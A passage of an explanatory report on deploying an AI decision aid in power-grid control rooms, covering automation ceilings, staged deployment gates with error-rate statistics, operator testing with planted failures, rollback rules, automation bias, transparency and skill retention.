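The same analysis shows a weakness of displays that only give information. An "Engine failure" message means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, and pilots can make mistakes when they translate the message into an action. Inagaki concluded that if pilots were always to make the decision, the display should show "Go" or "Abort", and so recommend an action instead of describing the failure. In an experiment, however, even with improved displays, decisions were less accurate than when authority passed between pilot and computer. This result can't be applied directly to overloads that develop over half an hour, but it shows that leaving the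 decision to a person can reduce accuracy when time is very short.

People also have the least attention to spare for an aid when they need it most. Inagaki cites an experiment in which tired participants were less likely to switch on automation even when they were supposed to use it. One solution is an aid that waits for the person and acts only as a last resort. An automatic system in combat aircraft warns the pilot of an impending collision with the ground and takes control only if the pilot doesn't respond. A grid aid could similarly give the operator most of the available time to respond and open a breaker only at the last safe moment.

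Starting with information is therefore a sensible default for tasks in which operators have time to choose and act. For tasks that are too fast for people, the company can instead be cautious by giving the aid full control over only a very small range of actions, such as one breaker on one line, after testing it in simulation and in shadow operation. In shadow operation, the aid runs on live data but operators don't see its output.

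### Setting a ceiling

Before the first version goes live, the company should also set the highest level the aid may reach without a new decision. Setting this limit early makes the company consider the risks while it has less at stake. After a year of good results, the next level will look like a small and profitable change, and managers may already have planned savings that depend on it. They will easily see how the aid performs in routine use, but will learn little from that about what happens when it is wrong.

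The National Research Council's 1998 panel set such a ceiling for air traffic control. It recommended high levels of automation for gathering, integrating and presenting information, and for choosing actions in tasks with little uncertainty and risk. For tasks with more uncertainty and risk, it recommended that automation do no more than suggest a preferred action. The panel also advised that controllers carry out a single suggested action by hand or by voice, to encourage them to review it first. On the grid, this advice would permit form C but not an "accept" button that sends the command to the breaker.

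The panel allowed for designs above the ceiling, but only if they prevented losses of vigilance, situation awareness, skill and teamwork. Such designs would also have to let people recover from failures and resolve a conflict after aircraft had come too close to each other. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants more automation. The panel added that the availability of a technology is not in itself a reason to automate.

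A grid company needs a separate ceiling for each task, since a single limit for the whole aid would be too strict for some tasks and too loose for others. Its first decisions might look like this:

| Task | First level | Ceiling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relieve an overload expected in half an hour | Form B | Form C, with the operator opening the breaker | Operators have time to compare remedies |
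| Relieve an overload that will disconnect a line within a minute | Form D, for a few approved actions that are easy to reverse | The same | A proper check takes too long |
| Disconnect a short circuit | Automatic relay | Automatic relay | People cannot respond in time |
| Restore supply after a blackout | Form A | Form B | The situation is rare, and mistakes may be hard to undo |

The written ceiling needs more detail than a form's letter. For the overload expected in half an hour, it could read: "The aid may recommend one switching action and must show at least one alternative. It may not send commands. During storm warnings it shows forecasts only." Next to the ceiling, the company should record the assumptions behind it, including the aid's expected error rate, the operators' error rates with right and wrong advice, and the relative severity of errors. Anyone can then see that the ceiling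 should be reviewed if, for example, the company assumed that operators follow 60% of wrong recommendations but they follow 80% in later tests.

The document should also name the person who can raise the highest permitted level, and that person shouldn't be the supplier or the manager whose budget depends on the savings. Changes that raise the level in practice need the same approval as new software, whether they are procedures that require operators to follow every recommendation or staff cuts that leave nobody with time to check them. Lowering the level should be much easier, so that a shift manager can switch from form C to form B at once if the recommendations start to look wrong.

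A fixed ceiling can become outdated. When the 1998 panel wrote its recommendations, it considered learning systems not yet ready for operational use, which is no longer a safe assumption. Inagaki objected to any general principle that people must always keep the final authority, and argued for settling the question with models, simulations and experiments. A review date partly addresses this problem, but better software removes only some of the reasons for a ceiling. A more accurate aid lowers p, but it may also make operators more complacent about its remaining errors. The company should therefore raise the ceiling only when it has new evidence about both p and operator complacency.

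## Tests to pass before moving to a higher level

A company can take its aid from the first level to the ceiling in deployment steps, each with a fixed set of permitted functions. Each new step has a gate, which is the evidence the company must have before that step begins.

### The eight deployment steps

For the grid aid, the steps could run in this order:

| Step | What happens | What it can show | What it cannot show |
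|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Replay of past data | The aid processes records of old overloads | Its errors in rare conditions, such as storms | How it copes with late or missing live data |
| 2. Shadow operation | The aid runs on live data, unseen by operators | Its error rate on today's network | Anything about the operators |
| 3. Information display (form A) | Operators see the line loads | Whether they find the right line sooner and notice a faulty reading | How they would use a forecast |
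| 4. Forecast or diagnosis (form B) | Operators also see the expected overload | Whether they catch wrong forecasts | Whether they would follow a wrong recommendation |
| 5. Recommendation after the operator's choice | The operator enters a remedy, then sees the aid's | Where the two differ, and who was right | What operators would choose if they saw the aid's remedy first |
| 6. Recommendation first (form C) | The operator sees the aid's remedy at once | Whether advice makes choices faster or better | How approval by a single click would change the checking |
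| 7. Execution on approval | One click sends the command to the breaker | How much time this saves, and whether operators still check | What happens when the operator is busy elsewhere |
| 8. Execution unless vetoed | The aid acts after a set time | How often vetoes come in time | Whether silence means agreement |

The action-selection boundary lies between steps 4 and 5. Few tasks will go through all eight steps, because each task has its own ceiling. In the previous section's example, the ceiling is step 6 for relieving an overload expected in half an hour and step 4 for restoring supply after a blackout.

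Replay is cheap and quickly provides many rare cases. If the grid has 50 storm overloads a year, ten years of records contain 500. But the records only show what happened after the operators' remedies, so the company needs a simulation of the network to compare that with what would have happened after the aid's. It should also withhold some years of data from the supplier, because an aid trained on the 2019 storms will perform better on them than on new storms.

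Shadow operation can also make a correct forecast look like a false alarm. Suppose the aid predicts at 14:10 that a line will pass its limit at 14:40, and an operator who cannot see the forecast reroutes the power at 14:20. The overload never happens, so a simple count would record a false alarm. To judge the forecast, the company has to calculate what the load would have been without the operator's action. Even then, shadow operation doesn't show whether operators will understand the aid's screen, which can confuse them even if the aid has run for a year without an error.

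Step 5 takes extra time, so it suits an overload half an hour away better than one that will disconnect a line within a minute. It gives the company two answers to every live case, one from the operator and one from the aid. Where they differ, the company can find out which was better and whether operators who changed their minds were right to. However, an operator who has just compared three remedies is well placed to spot a bad one, and may be easier to mislead at step 6. Operators in a hurry may also enter any remedy just to see the aid's. The company can detect this by checking whether their stated choices become quicker and worse.

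At step 8, a log of who opened the plan before the veto period ended is only partial evidence that they checked it, as the life-support experiment showed.

### Measuring the aid's errors

The company has to define an error before it counts errors. Several remedies may relieve the same overload, so *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* scores operators' solutions with two penalties. The system penalty adds up how far the parts of the network are outside their operating limits. The action penalty adds up the changes to the network, such as switching a generator on or off. The company could score the aid the same way, so that a remedy with nine switching actions ranks below an equally effective one with two.

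Errors caused by a faulty sensor should also count, even if the supplier objects that its software processed the data correctly. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Framing Automation and Human Error* that operators regard any loss of support or erroneous behaviour as a failure of the automation. This is the right view for a gate, because a wrong recommendation can overload a third line whatever caused it.

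The next question is how many cases the test needs. If the aid's true error rate is p, the chance that it gets through n independent cases without an error is (1 – p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below p, the company needs a clean run so long that this chance is at most 5%:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 – p)

For small rates, n is roughly 3 divided by p. The table uses the two unrounded break-even points from the comparison of forms B and C. The last column gives the length of a test that allows one error.

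| To show with 95% confidence | Cases with no error | Cases with one error |
|---|---|---|
| Aid error rate below 1.57% | 189 | 300 |
| Aid error rate below 0.32% | 938 | 1,486 |

At 1,000 overloads a year, the company needs about ten weeks of shadow operation to collect 189 cases and about 11 months to collect 938. It needs the longer period if wrong advice does five times as much harm as an ordinary error.

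Even a good aid will often fail a test that allows no errors. An aid with a 0.5% error rate is well below the 1.57% threshold, but has only a 39% chance of completing 189 cases without an error. If the test instead allows one error in 300 cases, its chance of passing rises to 56%. The company has to choose between these tests before it starts. If it restarts the count after every error, almost any aid will eventually pass. An aid with a 2% error rate would take about 2,200 cases on average, or a little over two years, to complete 189 in a row without an error.

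The formula also requires the cases to be independent. If one fallen line causes twenty overloads in an afternoon and the aid handles them all correctly, the company learns little more than it would from one overload.

The mix of conditions in the test also matters. The aid described earlier is wrong in 8 of 50 storm overloads (16%) but in only 2 of the other 950. If the company tested it on 189 overloads in a calm spring, the aid would have a 67% chance of making no errors. Testing it on 18 storm overloads would reveal at least one error with 95% probability. Showing that a good aid's error rate in storms is below 1.57% takes 189 storm cases, or almost four years of live operation. The company can use replay for most of these cases or keep form C switched off during storm warnings.

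### Measuring the operators

Live operation produces far too few wrong recommendations to test the operators. If the aid handles 1,000 cases a year and is wrong in 1% of them, a company with eight or ten crews gets ten wrong recommendations a year, about one per crew. The company therefore has to test operators in a simulator with planted errors.

If eight crews each face one planted error and all eight catch it, the true miss rate could still be as high as 31% by the same formula. If one crew misses it, the rate could be as high as 47%. At least 29 crews would have to be tested, without a miss, to show that crews miss fewer than 10% of such errors.

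The result from eight crews is still useful, because the cost calculation assumed that operators follow 60% of wrong recommendations. A company that wants stronger evidence could test the same crews again a few months later. However, the new results would not be independent of the first, and a crew that missed one planted error will probably look harder for the next. The company could also pool results with a neighbouring company that uses the same aid and similar procedures. Or it could record that the miss rate may be 31% and stay at a step where a missed error is easy to reverse.

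Planting errors in an aid's advice is a useful test only if the aid also gives correct advice, because an operator who ignores the aid altogether would reject the errors too. *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of ACAT in the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's replica control room. ACAT is a prototype neural network that recommends how to keep the power grid within its limits if a piece of equipment fails. The participant, a research engineer with control-room experience, solved the same scenarios with and without ACAT, but never the same one twice in a day. ACAT made no significant difference to speed or to the number of actions, partly because the participant often disregarded its advice and preferred the operations manual.

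An operator who ignores the aid will rarely accept its wrong advice, so rarely accepting wrong advice doesn't prove careful checking. The test should therefore compare how often the operator accepts right recommendations with how often they accept wrong ones. An operator who accepts 95% of right recommendations and 20% of wrong ones can tell them apart. One who accepts 95% and 90% is barely checking, and one who accepts 25% and 20% gets almost no use from the aid.

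The company can't set the aid's pass mark until it has tested the operators, because the mark depends on these rates. If simulator sessions show that operators follow 80% of wrong recommendations instead of 60%, form C's break-even point falls from 1.57% to 1.13%, and the aid needs 264 error-free cases instead of 189.

The other measures at each gate concern the condition of the operators while they use the aid:

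- Awareness. The usual method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, which Endsley developed. The simulation freezes without warning, the screens go blank, and the operators answer questions. What is the load on line 12? Why is it high? Will it pass its limit in the next half hour?
- Workload. The NASA Task Load Index asks people to rate mental, physical and time demands, as well as their performance, effort and frustration. Researchers can also record heart rate variability, which falls as mental load rises.
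- Time to take over. The aid stops in the middle of a scenario, and the company measures how long the operators take to notice, to begin a correct remedy and to bring every line back within its limits.

Situation awareness scores need the most caution. The questions must come at the same points in the scenario with and without the aid, and in the chemical-plant experiment they did not. Skraaning and Jamieson argue that no measure of situation awareness has been validated well enough for process control. They were defending their own contested questionnaire, but their argument is a reason not to move an aid to a higher level on awareness scores alone. If awareness clearly falls, the company should still find the cause before moving the aid up.

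The test of how long crews need to take over again uses the slowest crew's result. The company may already have a list of tasks to test. According to *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021), a North American reliability standard requires the companies that run the grid to list their real-time tasks that affect reliability and to have a training programme that validates their staff's ability to do each one. Running some of those existing checks with the aid switched off would cost relatively little.

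### Which failures to plant

A blank screen is the easiest failure to simulate, but also the easiest for operators to notice. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), by Skraaning and Jamieson, who also ran the nuclear study, offers a broader choice of failures. It groups the ways automation fails into three categories and adds a fourth for human and organisational slips. The aviation examples below come from their later reply to fifteen commentaries on the article.

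| Category | Example from aviation | What to plant in the grid aid |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary failure: a function is lost | Ice on the instruments left a Midwest Express flight without reliable airspeed readings | The forecast disappears |
| Systemic failure: components, software and conditions combine badly | An active automatic system hid a component failure on an Air Transat flight | Form C recommends a breaker without allowing for a line that went out for maintenance an hour ago |
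| Interaction breakdown: the design misleads its users | The automation on an Asiana flight entered an unexpected or hidden mode | The aid changes to its storm settings with only a small symbol on the screen |
| Human or organisational slip | Someone deactivated automation by accident on an Eastern Air Lines flight | The day shift turns off the forecast for one line and doesn't tell the night shift |

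A test with one failure from each row would cover more kinds of failure than most experiments do. Skraaning and Jamieson report that Kanaan and Donmez sorted 93 failures from studies of driving automation into these categories. About 88% of the studies used hidden or unexpected modes, and only two used systemic failures. Systemic failures deserve more attention in a control room because the aid appears to be working and its advice looks normal.

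The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft show why such a test should check whether operators can see the signals an aid relies on. The aircraft's MCAS system was supposed to push the nose down when the aircraft was close to a stall. Its sensor wrongly indicated a stall from the start of the flight, while the aircraft accelerated and climbed normally. The pilots' instruments did not show this signal, but van Paassen and colleagues argue that a person who could see it would have concluded that the sensor was faulty.

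A planted error should come with enough information for a careful operator to detect it. If nothing available to the crew contradicts the recommendation, the company should record a defect in the design rather than a miss by the crew.

Boeing's designers and test pilots expected crews to handle an MCAS failure with an existing checklist. But the sensor fault also set off many other alarms and instrument errors, and the pilots were busy diagnosing those when MCAS began to act. The grid company should likewise include in its tests the alarms and telephone calls that would accompany the failure, because a crew that catches a wrong recommendation in a quiet room may miss it when forty alarms are sounding.

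The timing of failures matters too. In a commentary that Skraaning and Jamieson quote, Loft criticised experiments, including his own, that scatter a fixed number of failures at random. Participants in such experiments can learn only how often the automation fails, whereas professionals also learn in which situations it fails. If the replay shows that form C does badly when several lines are out for maintenance, some of the planted errors should occur under those conditions. Others should occur in situations where the aid has always been right, because operators will least expect them there.

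Skraaning and Jamieson designed the taxonomy to make experiments more realistic, and it doesn't rank the categories by danger. They accept that nobody has yet shown how each category affects human performance. They are studying systemic failures in nuclear simulators, and a conference programme from IFE (2024), the Norwegian institute where Skraaning works, lists a second experiment. Until such results are available, a company's own testing is its best guide to which failures its crews find hardest.

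### Borrowing from established practice

Nuclear regulators have long required tests of people and equipment together. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission use the *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2012), better known as NUREG-0711, to review how applicants for reactor licences have designed for human operators. The review includes integrated system validation. In a paper in an OECD Nuclear Energy Agency collection (2021), O'Hara describes this as using performance-based tests to determine whether hardware, software and personnel together meet the requirements and support safe operation.

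An earlier document from the commission, or NRC, explains when test results justify a prediction about real operation. It names four forms of validity, and each one suggests a question for the grid company's gate:

- System representation: did the crews use the version of the aid, the screens and the procedures that will go into service?
- Performance representation: do the measures reflect what matters, such as lines within their limits, or only what is easy to log?
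- Test design: could practice explain the result, for instance because every crew worked without the aid first and with it second?
- Statistical conclusion: were there enough cases and crews to support the claim?

The company should choose crews for the tests with the same mix of experience and roles as its real shifts. If only volunteers from the day shift take part, the results may not apply to a night crew with two trainees.

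The Human Readiness Level scale, a US standard from 2021, helps projects decide which tests to run early and which to run late. According to *A Primer on the Human Readiness Level Scale (ANSI/HFES 400-2021)*, it has nine levels in three phases. Levels 1 to 3 cover basic research and development, 4 to 6 cover demonstrations of the technology, and 7 to 9 cover full-scale testing, production and deployment. Each level has questions, exit criteria and examples of the evidence a project needs to move on.

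The human scale runs parallel to the older Technology Readiness Levels, which describe how mature the technology is. Sandia National Laboratories' *Setting standards* uses level 4 as an example. At that level, the technology scale covers laboratory tests of components, and the human scale covers comparable work on the users' side, such as modelling and tests of single parts of a task.

With two scales, a company can see when one side of a project has fallen behind. After 938 error-free cases in shadow operation, the grid aid may be technically close to deployment even though no operator has used it. A draft of the standard, *Human Readiness Level Scale in the System Development Process* (Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, 2021), includes a section on assessing the risk that such a mismatch creates for a project.

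The ACAT test is an example of early human testing, done when the tool was only at technology level 3. It had one participant, so it could not establish any rates. But it revealed that ACAT identified places by number, while operators know substations by name, and that some recommendations conflicted with normal operating practice. Wenskovitch and colleagues also found a slightly higher mental load with ACAT early in the trials. Shadow operation would not have revealed the problem with the numbers. A sensible company would run a small test like this before step 3 and again before step 5, and save its full crews for the gates.

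The company still has to set the aid's maximum acceptable error rate from its own cost calculation, because neither NUREG-0711 nor the readiness scale gives one.

### Going back a step

The company should write its rollback rules before each step begins, when nobody has a result to defend. One rule could be that three wrong recommendations in any block of 100 cases return the aid to a lower level. If the aid's true error rate is still 0.5%, the chance of triggering this rule is about 1.4% in each block, or about 13% in a year with ten blocks. If the error rate has risen to 4%, there is a 77% chance of triggering the rule within a single block, which takes about five weeks. A limit of two errors would detect the increase sooner but would also send good aids back more often.

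Some events should count immediately, without any statistics. These include a wrong action that the operators could not reverse and a failed attempt to take over by hand. Cassiadoro and colleagues list being able to take manual control when a tool malfunctions as one condition for control-room staff to accept it.

Changes in the operators can also send an aid back, even if its software is as accurate as ever. The company should return to an earlier step if any of these happens:

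- In simulator sessions, operators accept more wrong recommendations than the cost calculation assumed.
- The slowest crew needs more time to take over than the grid allows.
- Operators approve actions much faster than anyone could check them.

How far the aid goes back depends on what failed. If form C forecasts correctly but chooses poor remedies, the company can return to step 4 and keep the forecasts. If the forecasts are wrong, step 4 is unsafe too, and the aid should return to shadow operation. If operators have stopped checking at step 6, the company may instead return to step 5, where they must state their own choices again.

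An updated model has to pass its tests again, because the 189 error-free cases were evidence about the old model. The new one may be better on average but still fail in cases that the old one handled well, where operators have learned not to worry. The company should repeat the replay and look separately at every case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The new model then needs its own period of shadow operation, during which the old one can stay in service. If the screen or the pattern of errors has changed, the operators need new tests too.

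New operating conditions have the same effect even when the software hasn't changed. The draft readiness standard defines an operational envelope as the tasks and conditions in which a system can be safely operated. For the grid aid, the envelope might exclude storms, more than three lines out for maintenance, or a wind farm that opened after the test. Outside the envelope, the aid should automatically drop to the last step the company has tested in those conditions.

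No one can list every such condition in advance. Van Paassen and colleagues distinguish closed systems, such as a lift that moves in its own shaft between fixed floors, from open ones, such as street traffic, where the surroundings keep changing. Tests of a lift can cover nearly everything it will encounter. A grid is more open because weather, customers and construction work all affect it. Shift managers should therefore use their authority to lower the level even when something just seems unfamiliar.

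### How gates go wrong

A fixed date can lead a company to move to a higher level before it has enough evidence. Suppose the board has announced form C for 1 October, and a mild summer has brought only 60 overloads. Even if the aid handled all of them correctly, its true error rate could still be 4.9%, well above the 2.7% at which form C becomes worse than no aid. The company can avoid this by planning for a number of cases and letting the date move. It can also add replayed cases, provided that it reports them separately from the live ones.

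Another mistake is to use results from one side of the action-selection boundary as evidence about the other. After two good years with form B, a supplier may propose skipping the gate for form C because the aid "has proved itself". Those years are good evidence about the aid's forecasts, but they provide no evidence about its remedies, or about how often operators would accept a wrong one, because the operators chose every remedy themselves. The reverse is also a mistake, because operators who reject bad recommendations at step 6 may still overlook a wrong forecast if they treat it as fact and check only the remedy.

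Test cases become less reliable when they are reused. If the supplier adjusts the aid after every failed replay and then runs the same 189 cases again, the aid will eventually pass because it has been fitted to those cases. Crews also talk to one another, so the fifth crew to enter the simulator may already know which recommendation is wrong. The company therefore needs new cases for every attempt and several versions of each planted failure.

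The hardest problem to notice is that operators start to accept everything the aid recommends. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, argues from evidence in aviation, medicine and nuclear work that even when a system is highly accurate, experts who use it verify less, consider fewer explanations and become less likely to detect errors when the automation fails.

Uncritical acceptance also makes the evidence for the next gate unreliable. Suppose operators at step 6 accept 99% of recommendations, and the company concludes that 99% are right. If the operators have stopped checking, they would have accepted bad remedies as readily as good ones, so the acceptance rate doesn't show how many were right. The company should judge the recommendations by what happened on the network or by a separate review. Reviewers should work out their own remedies before seeing the aid's, since otherwise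 they may also begin to accept everything.

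## Keeping operators able to catch errors and take over

An operator who catches a wrong recommendation at the gate may miss a similar one a year later, after hundreds of correct ones. A company can try to prevent this by training operators on examples of the aid failing, explaining how it reached its answer, asking for their own judgement before they see the aid's, and having them occasionally work without it. Some of these measures help against only one kind of error, and explanations can make people more likely to follow wrong advice.

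### Training with failures

The easiest measure is to warn operators that the aid can fail. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) tested whether experiencing failures works better than a warning alone. They trained 24 engineering students on an earlier version of the life-support simulation. The aid raised an alarm, named the fault and listed the necessary actions, much like form C. All the students were warned that it might fail. The aid then worked perfectly throughout training for half of them and missed two of the ten training faults for the other half.

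In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly but did not report the tenth. Of the students who had received only the warning, 80% overlooked that fault until the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures. These figures probably represent 8 of 10 students and 2 of 11, so the size of the effect is uncertain, although chance is unlikely to explain the difference (p < .01). The students who had experienced failures had also checked the system more often while the aid reported no faults, opening about 19 readings a minute compared with 14 in the other group.

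Learning in training that the alarm could stay silent did not teach students to doubt the aid's diagnoses. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of all the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues also describe a companion experiment in which participants experienced wrong diagnoses during training. These participants later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not watch the system more closely while the aid was silent.

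A grid company therefore has to train operators on each function separately. Operators who have seen form B miss an overload may still believe a forecast that names the wrong line. With form C, the training should include a missed overload, a wrong forecast and a wrong recommendation, and the trainer should make sure operators learn of each failure they overlooked.

The best figures on wrong diagnoses come from the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, in which 88 students used the execution aid. Half received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. The aid then worked correctly for either 5 or 20 faults before giving everyone a wrong diagnosis.

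| Students who followed the final wrong diagnosis | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| After 5 correct diagnoses | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| After 20 correct diagnoses | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

A single early failure of the aid seems to have prevented most of these errors, although the numbers are small and the effect is barely significant (exact test, p = .049). In the groups with the longer session, students who had experienced an early failure opened 97% of the readings they needed to check a diagnosis, compared with 92% for the others, and did not take detectably longer. Their trust in the aid took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but they kept checking afterward.

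The session took about two hours, so it doesn't show how long the effect lasts on the job. When Bahner and colleagues' students met a second silent failure later in the test, those who had received only the warning did nearly as well as those who had been trained, with 22% overlooking it compared with 18%. One real failure had taught them what the others had learned in training. The main benefit of the training may therefore be that operators meet their first failure in a simulator instead of on the grid.

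*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) concluded from the literature that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that experts are prone to it too. The later experiment, which Manzey also led, shows that experiencing failures can reduce these errors but not eliminate them. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had made every necessary check, so training them to open more readings would not have helped.

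### Showing how the aid reached its answer

Suppose form C recommends a breaker and shows the assumption that line 7 was in service. An operator who knows that a crew took line 7 out an hour ago can see the mistake immediately. If the assumption weren't shown, the operator would have to redo much of the analysis to find the mistake.

Human-factors researchers call this property transparency, but the word has almost the opposite meaning in some branches of engineering. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, distinguish "seeing into" automation, which means its goals and workings are visible, from "seeing through" it, which means it works without the user noticing. Boeing took the second approach with MCAS on the 737 MAX, leaving it out of the flight crew manual and the training for pilots switching to the new aircraft.

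Hidden automation is sometimes the right choice. Skraaning and colleagues point to electronic stability control in cars, which silently corrects a loss of grip and saves thousands of lives a year. But drivers don't have to approve its corrections, whereas operators using form C have to accept or reject each recommendation.

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three full-scope simulator experiments that tested transparency with licensed nuclear crews. In the first two, crews performed better when displays showed what interlocks, controllers and other local automatic functions were doing. In the third, automation carried out the steps of operating procedures, and separate displays showing its activity did not improve crew performance.

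The third experiment changed both the kind of automation and where crews saw the information, so it cannot show whether transparency works less well for automation that carries out procedures or whether the separate displays were the problem. The second possibility fits *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), a review of 17 controlled experiments. It found a general trend in favour of transparency, particularly when people responded to an aid's proposals or supervised it, but the results varied with the task and with how well designers had built the information into the main display. A grid company would do well to mark line 7 on the network diagram operators already use, instead of explaining the assumption in another window.

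Similar evidence comes from shipping. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 navigators interpret information from an autonomous system that avoids collisions and groundings. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency in such systems affected situation awareness and task performance but not mental workload.

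The leading design model, which comes from US military research, has less support. It sets out levels of information that an aid should disclose, from its current plan to its reasons and predictions. Skraaning and colleagues found that more disclosure improved task performance and trust in some experiments, but that effects on awareness were small or absent. Designers had also put different information at the same level, which makes the experiments hard to compare. A 2009 simulator experiment in Halden, Norway, showed that too much disclosure can overload operators and distract them from their main tasks.

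The greater danger is that an explanation persuades people without helping them to judge. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), participants in a simulated ship-collision task followed an imperfect aid more often, and performed better, when they were told which attributes it used for its recommendations. If an aid is usually right, following it more often improves the average result even when people catch no more of its mistakes. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) looked at right and wrong advice separately on three sets of reading and reasoning tasks, and found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

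The invented figures for form C show how this could go unnoticed. With an aid that is wrong in 1% of 1,000 cases, operators made 4 errors when it was right and 6 when it was wrong. Suppose a persuasive explanation halves their error rate with right advice, from 0.4% to 0.2%, but raises the share of wrong recommendations they follow from 60% to 80%. They now make 2 errors when the aid is right and 8 when it is wrong. The total is still 10, but more of the errors come from following wrong advice, and those errors may do more damage.

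The company can reduce this risk by displaying facts that operators can check, such as "line 7 in service", which they can compare with the maintenance list. A claim like "this breaker offers the best relief" gives them nothing to check. The company probably does not need to let each operator choose how much information to see. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues report that people used automation more accurately when it was more transparent, but that letting them choose the level of transparency brought no more benefit than a fixed setting.

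### Asking for the operator's judgement first

An operator who chooses a remedy before seeing the aid's can compare the two and recheck them if they differ. The operator will also have read the line loads for a purpose, which may reduce the risk of looking at a reading without taking it in.

The evidence for this measure comes mostly from outside control rooms. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) ran an online experiment in which 199 people had to make meals healthier with advice from a simulated AI. Three designs required people to make their own choice before seeing the advice, wait for it, or ask for it. Together, these designs led people to follow fewer wrong recommendations than they did when the advice and an explanation appeared immediately. But participants rated the most effective designs worst, and the benefit was larger for people who enjoy demanding thought.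 Trained operators may react differently, since checking is part of their job.

On the grid, judgement-first would also take time. If an operator needs four minutes to find a remedy without the aid, doing so for all 1,000 overloads takes about 67 hours a year. It can also reduce accuracy, because people may defend a choice once they have made it. Suppose the procedure cuts the share of wrong recommendations that operators follow from 60% to 30%. At an aid error rate of 1%, that prevents three errors a year. But if operators also stick to more of their own mistakes when the aid is right, raising their error rate in those cases from 0.4% to 0.7%, they make about three additional errors a year, which cancels the gain.

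A company could therefore require operators to judge first, before seeing the AI's advice, in only a random tenth of the cases that allow time for it. That would take less than seven hours a year and give operators about 100 chances to practise. It would not directly protect the other 900 decisions, but operators would keep getting some practice on the job. The company could also compare operators' own choices from year to year to see whether those choices are getting worse.

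For the remaining cases, a lighter version might be enough. Before form C shows its recommendation, the operator could enter the load on the affected line and the name of any neighbouring line out of service. This takes seconds and requires the operator to take in the readings. Nobody has shown that it prevents errors in a control room, so the company would have to test it by showing operators wrong recommendations.

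### Practice without the aid

In the life-support experiment, the execution aid slightly weakened students' manual control after only two hours. Manzey and colleagues warn that the loss may be greater in real work than in such short sessions.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors spot polyps in the bowel. They compared only examinations that doctors carried out without the AI, 795 in the three months before its introduction and 648 in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

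This observational study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without the AI, and it compared different patients before and after. A change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could therefore explain part of the fall. The doctors may also have paid less attention when the AI was off without having lost any skill. Still, the result is a warning for companies that consider information aids harmless, because the AI in these centres pointed out suspicious areas and left the decision to the doctor, which resembles form A or B more than form D.

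Operators should practise whatever part of the work the aid has taken over. Those who use form B need to practise forecasting overloads without it, and those who use form C need to practise comparing remedies. Opening breakers by hand once a month would do little to maintain either skill. The company can schedule some of this practice on calm days with the aid switched off, but operators should practise handling storms and blackouts in the simulator. None of these studies establishes how often people need to practise. The company could begin with a session every three months and shorten the interval if takeover times increase.

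Even well-trained operators may have too little time to take over. Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, observe that people can need ten minutes to notice, understand and correctly handle a crisis. They base this figure on accidents and expert knowledge rather than a controlled experiment, so it isn't a standard value. Still, if form D stops three minutes before a line disconnects, the company should not rely on operators to take over. It needs an automatic fallback that puts the network in a safe state.

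### Matching the measures to the level

Each form of the grid aid needs the measures for the earlier forms as well as its own:

| Form | What operators must still be able to do | Measures to add |
|---|---|---|
| A: display | Notice a wrong, old or missing reading | Show the age and source of each reading; train with faulty sensors |
| B: forecast | Judge for themselves whether a line will overload | Show the forecast's assumptions; train with missing and wrong forecasts; practise forecasting |
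| C: recommendation | Find and compare remedies | Show an alternative; ask for the operator's remedy first in some cases; train with wrong recommendations |
| D: execution | Know what the aid has done and continue by hand | Show current and planned actions; train with sudden stops; practise switching; provide an automatic fallback |

Most of these measures are meant to change what operators do. Johnsen and Park use the hierarchy of controls, a safety engineering ranking that puts removing a hazard first and procedures and training near the bottom. If form C sometimes fails to account for a line that is out for maintenance, the company should first connect form C to the maintenance schedule. Training operators to catch the error is a useful second defence, but they will still miss it on some nights.

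The organisation also affects how carefully operators check an aid's advice. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traces automation bias to users, technical design and organisations. An operator with good training and a clear display will still accept too much of the advice unchecked if the shift has half the staff it needs.

### What the EU AI Act requires

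Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets requirements for human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including AI used as a safety component in the supply of electricity. An aid that switches breakers to prevent overloads fits this category much more clearly than a simple display or forecast, whose status depends on its role in protecting the network.

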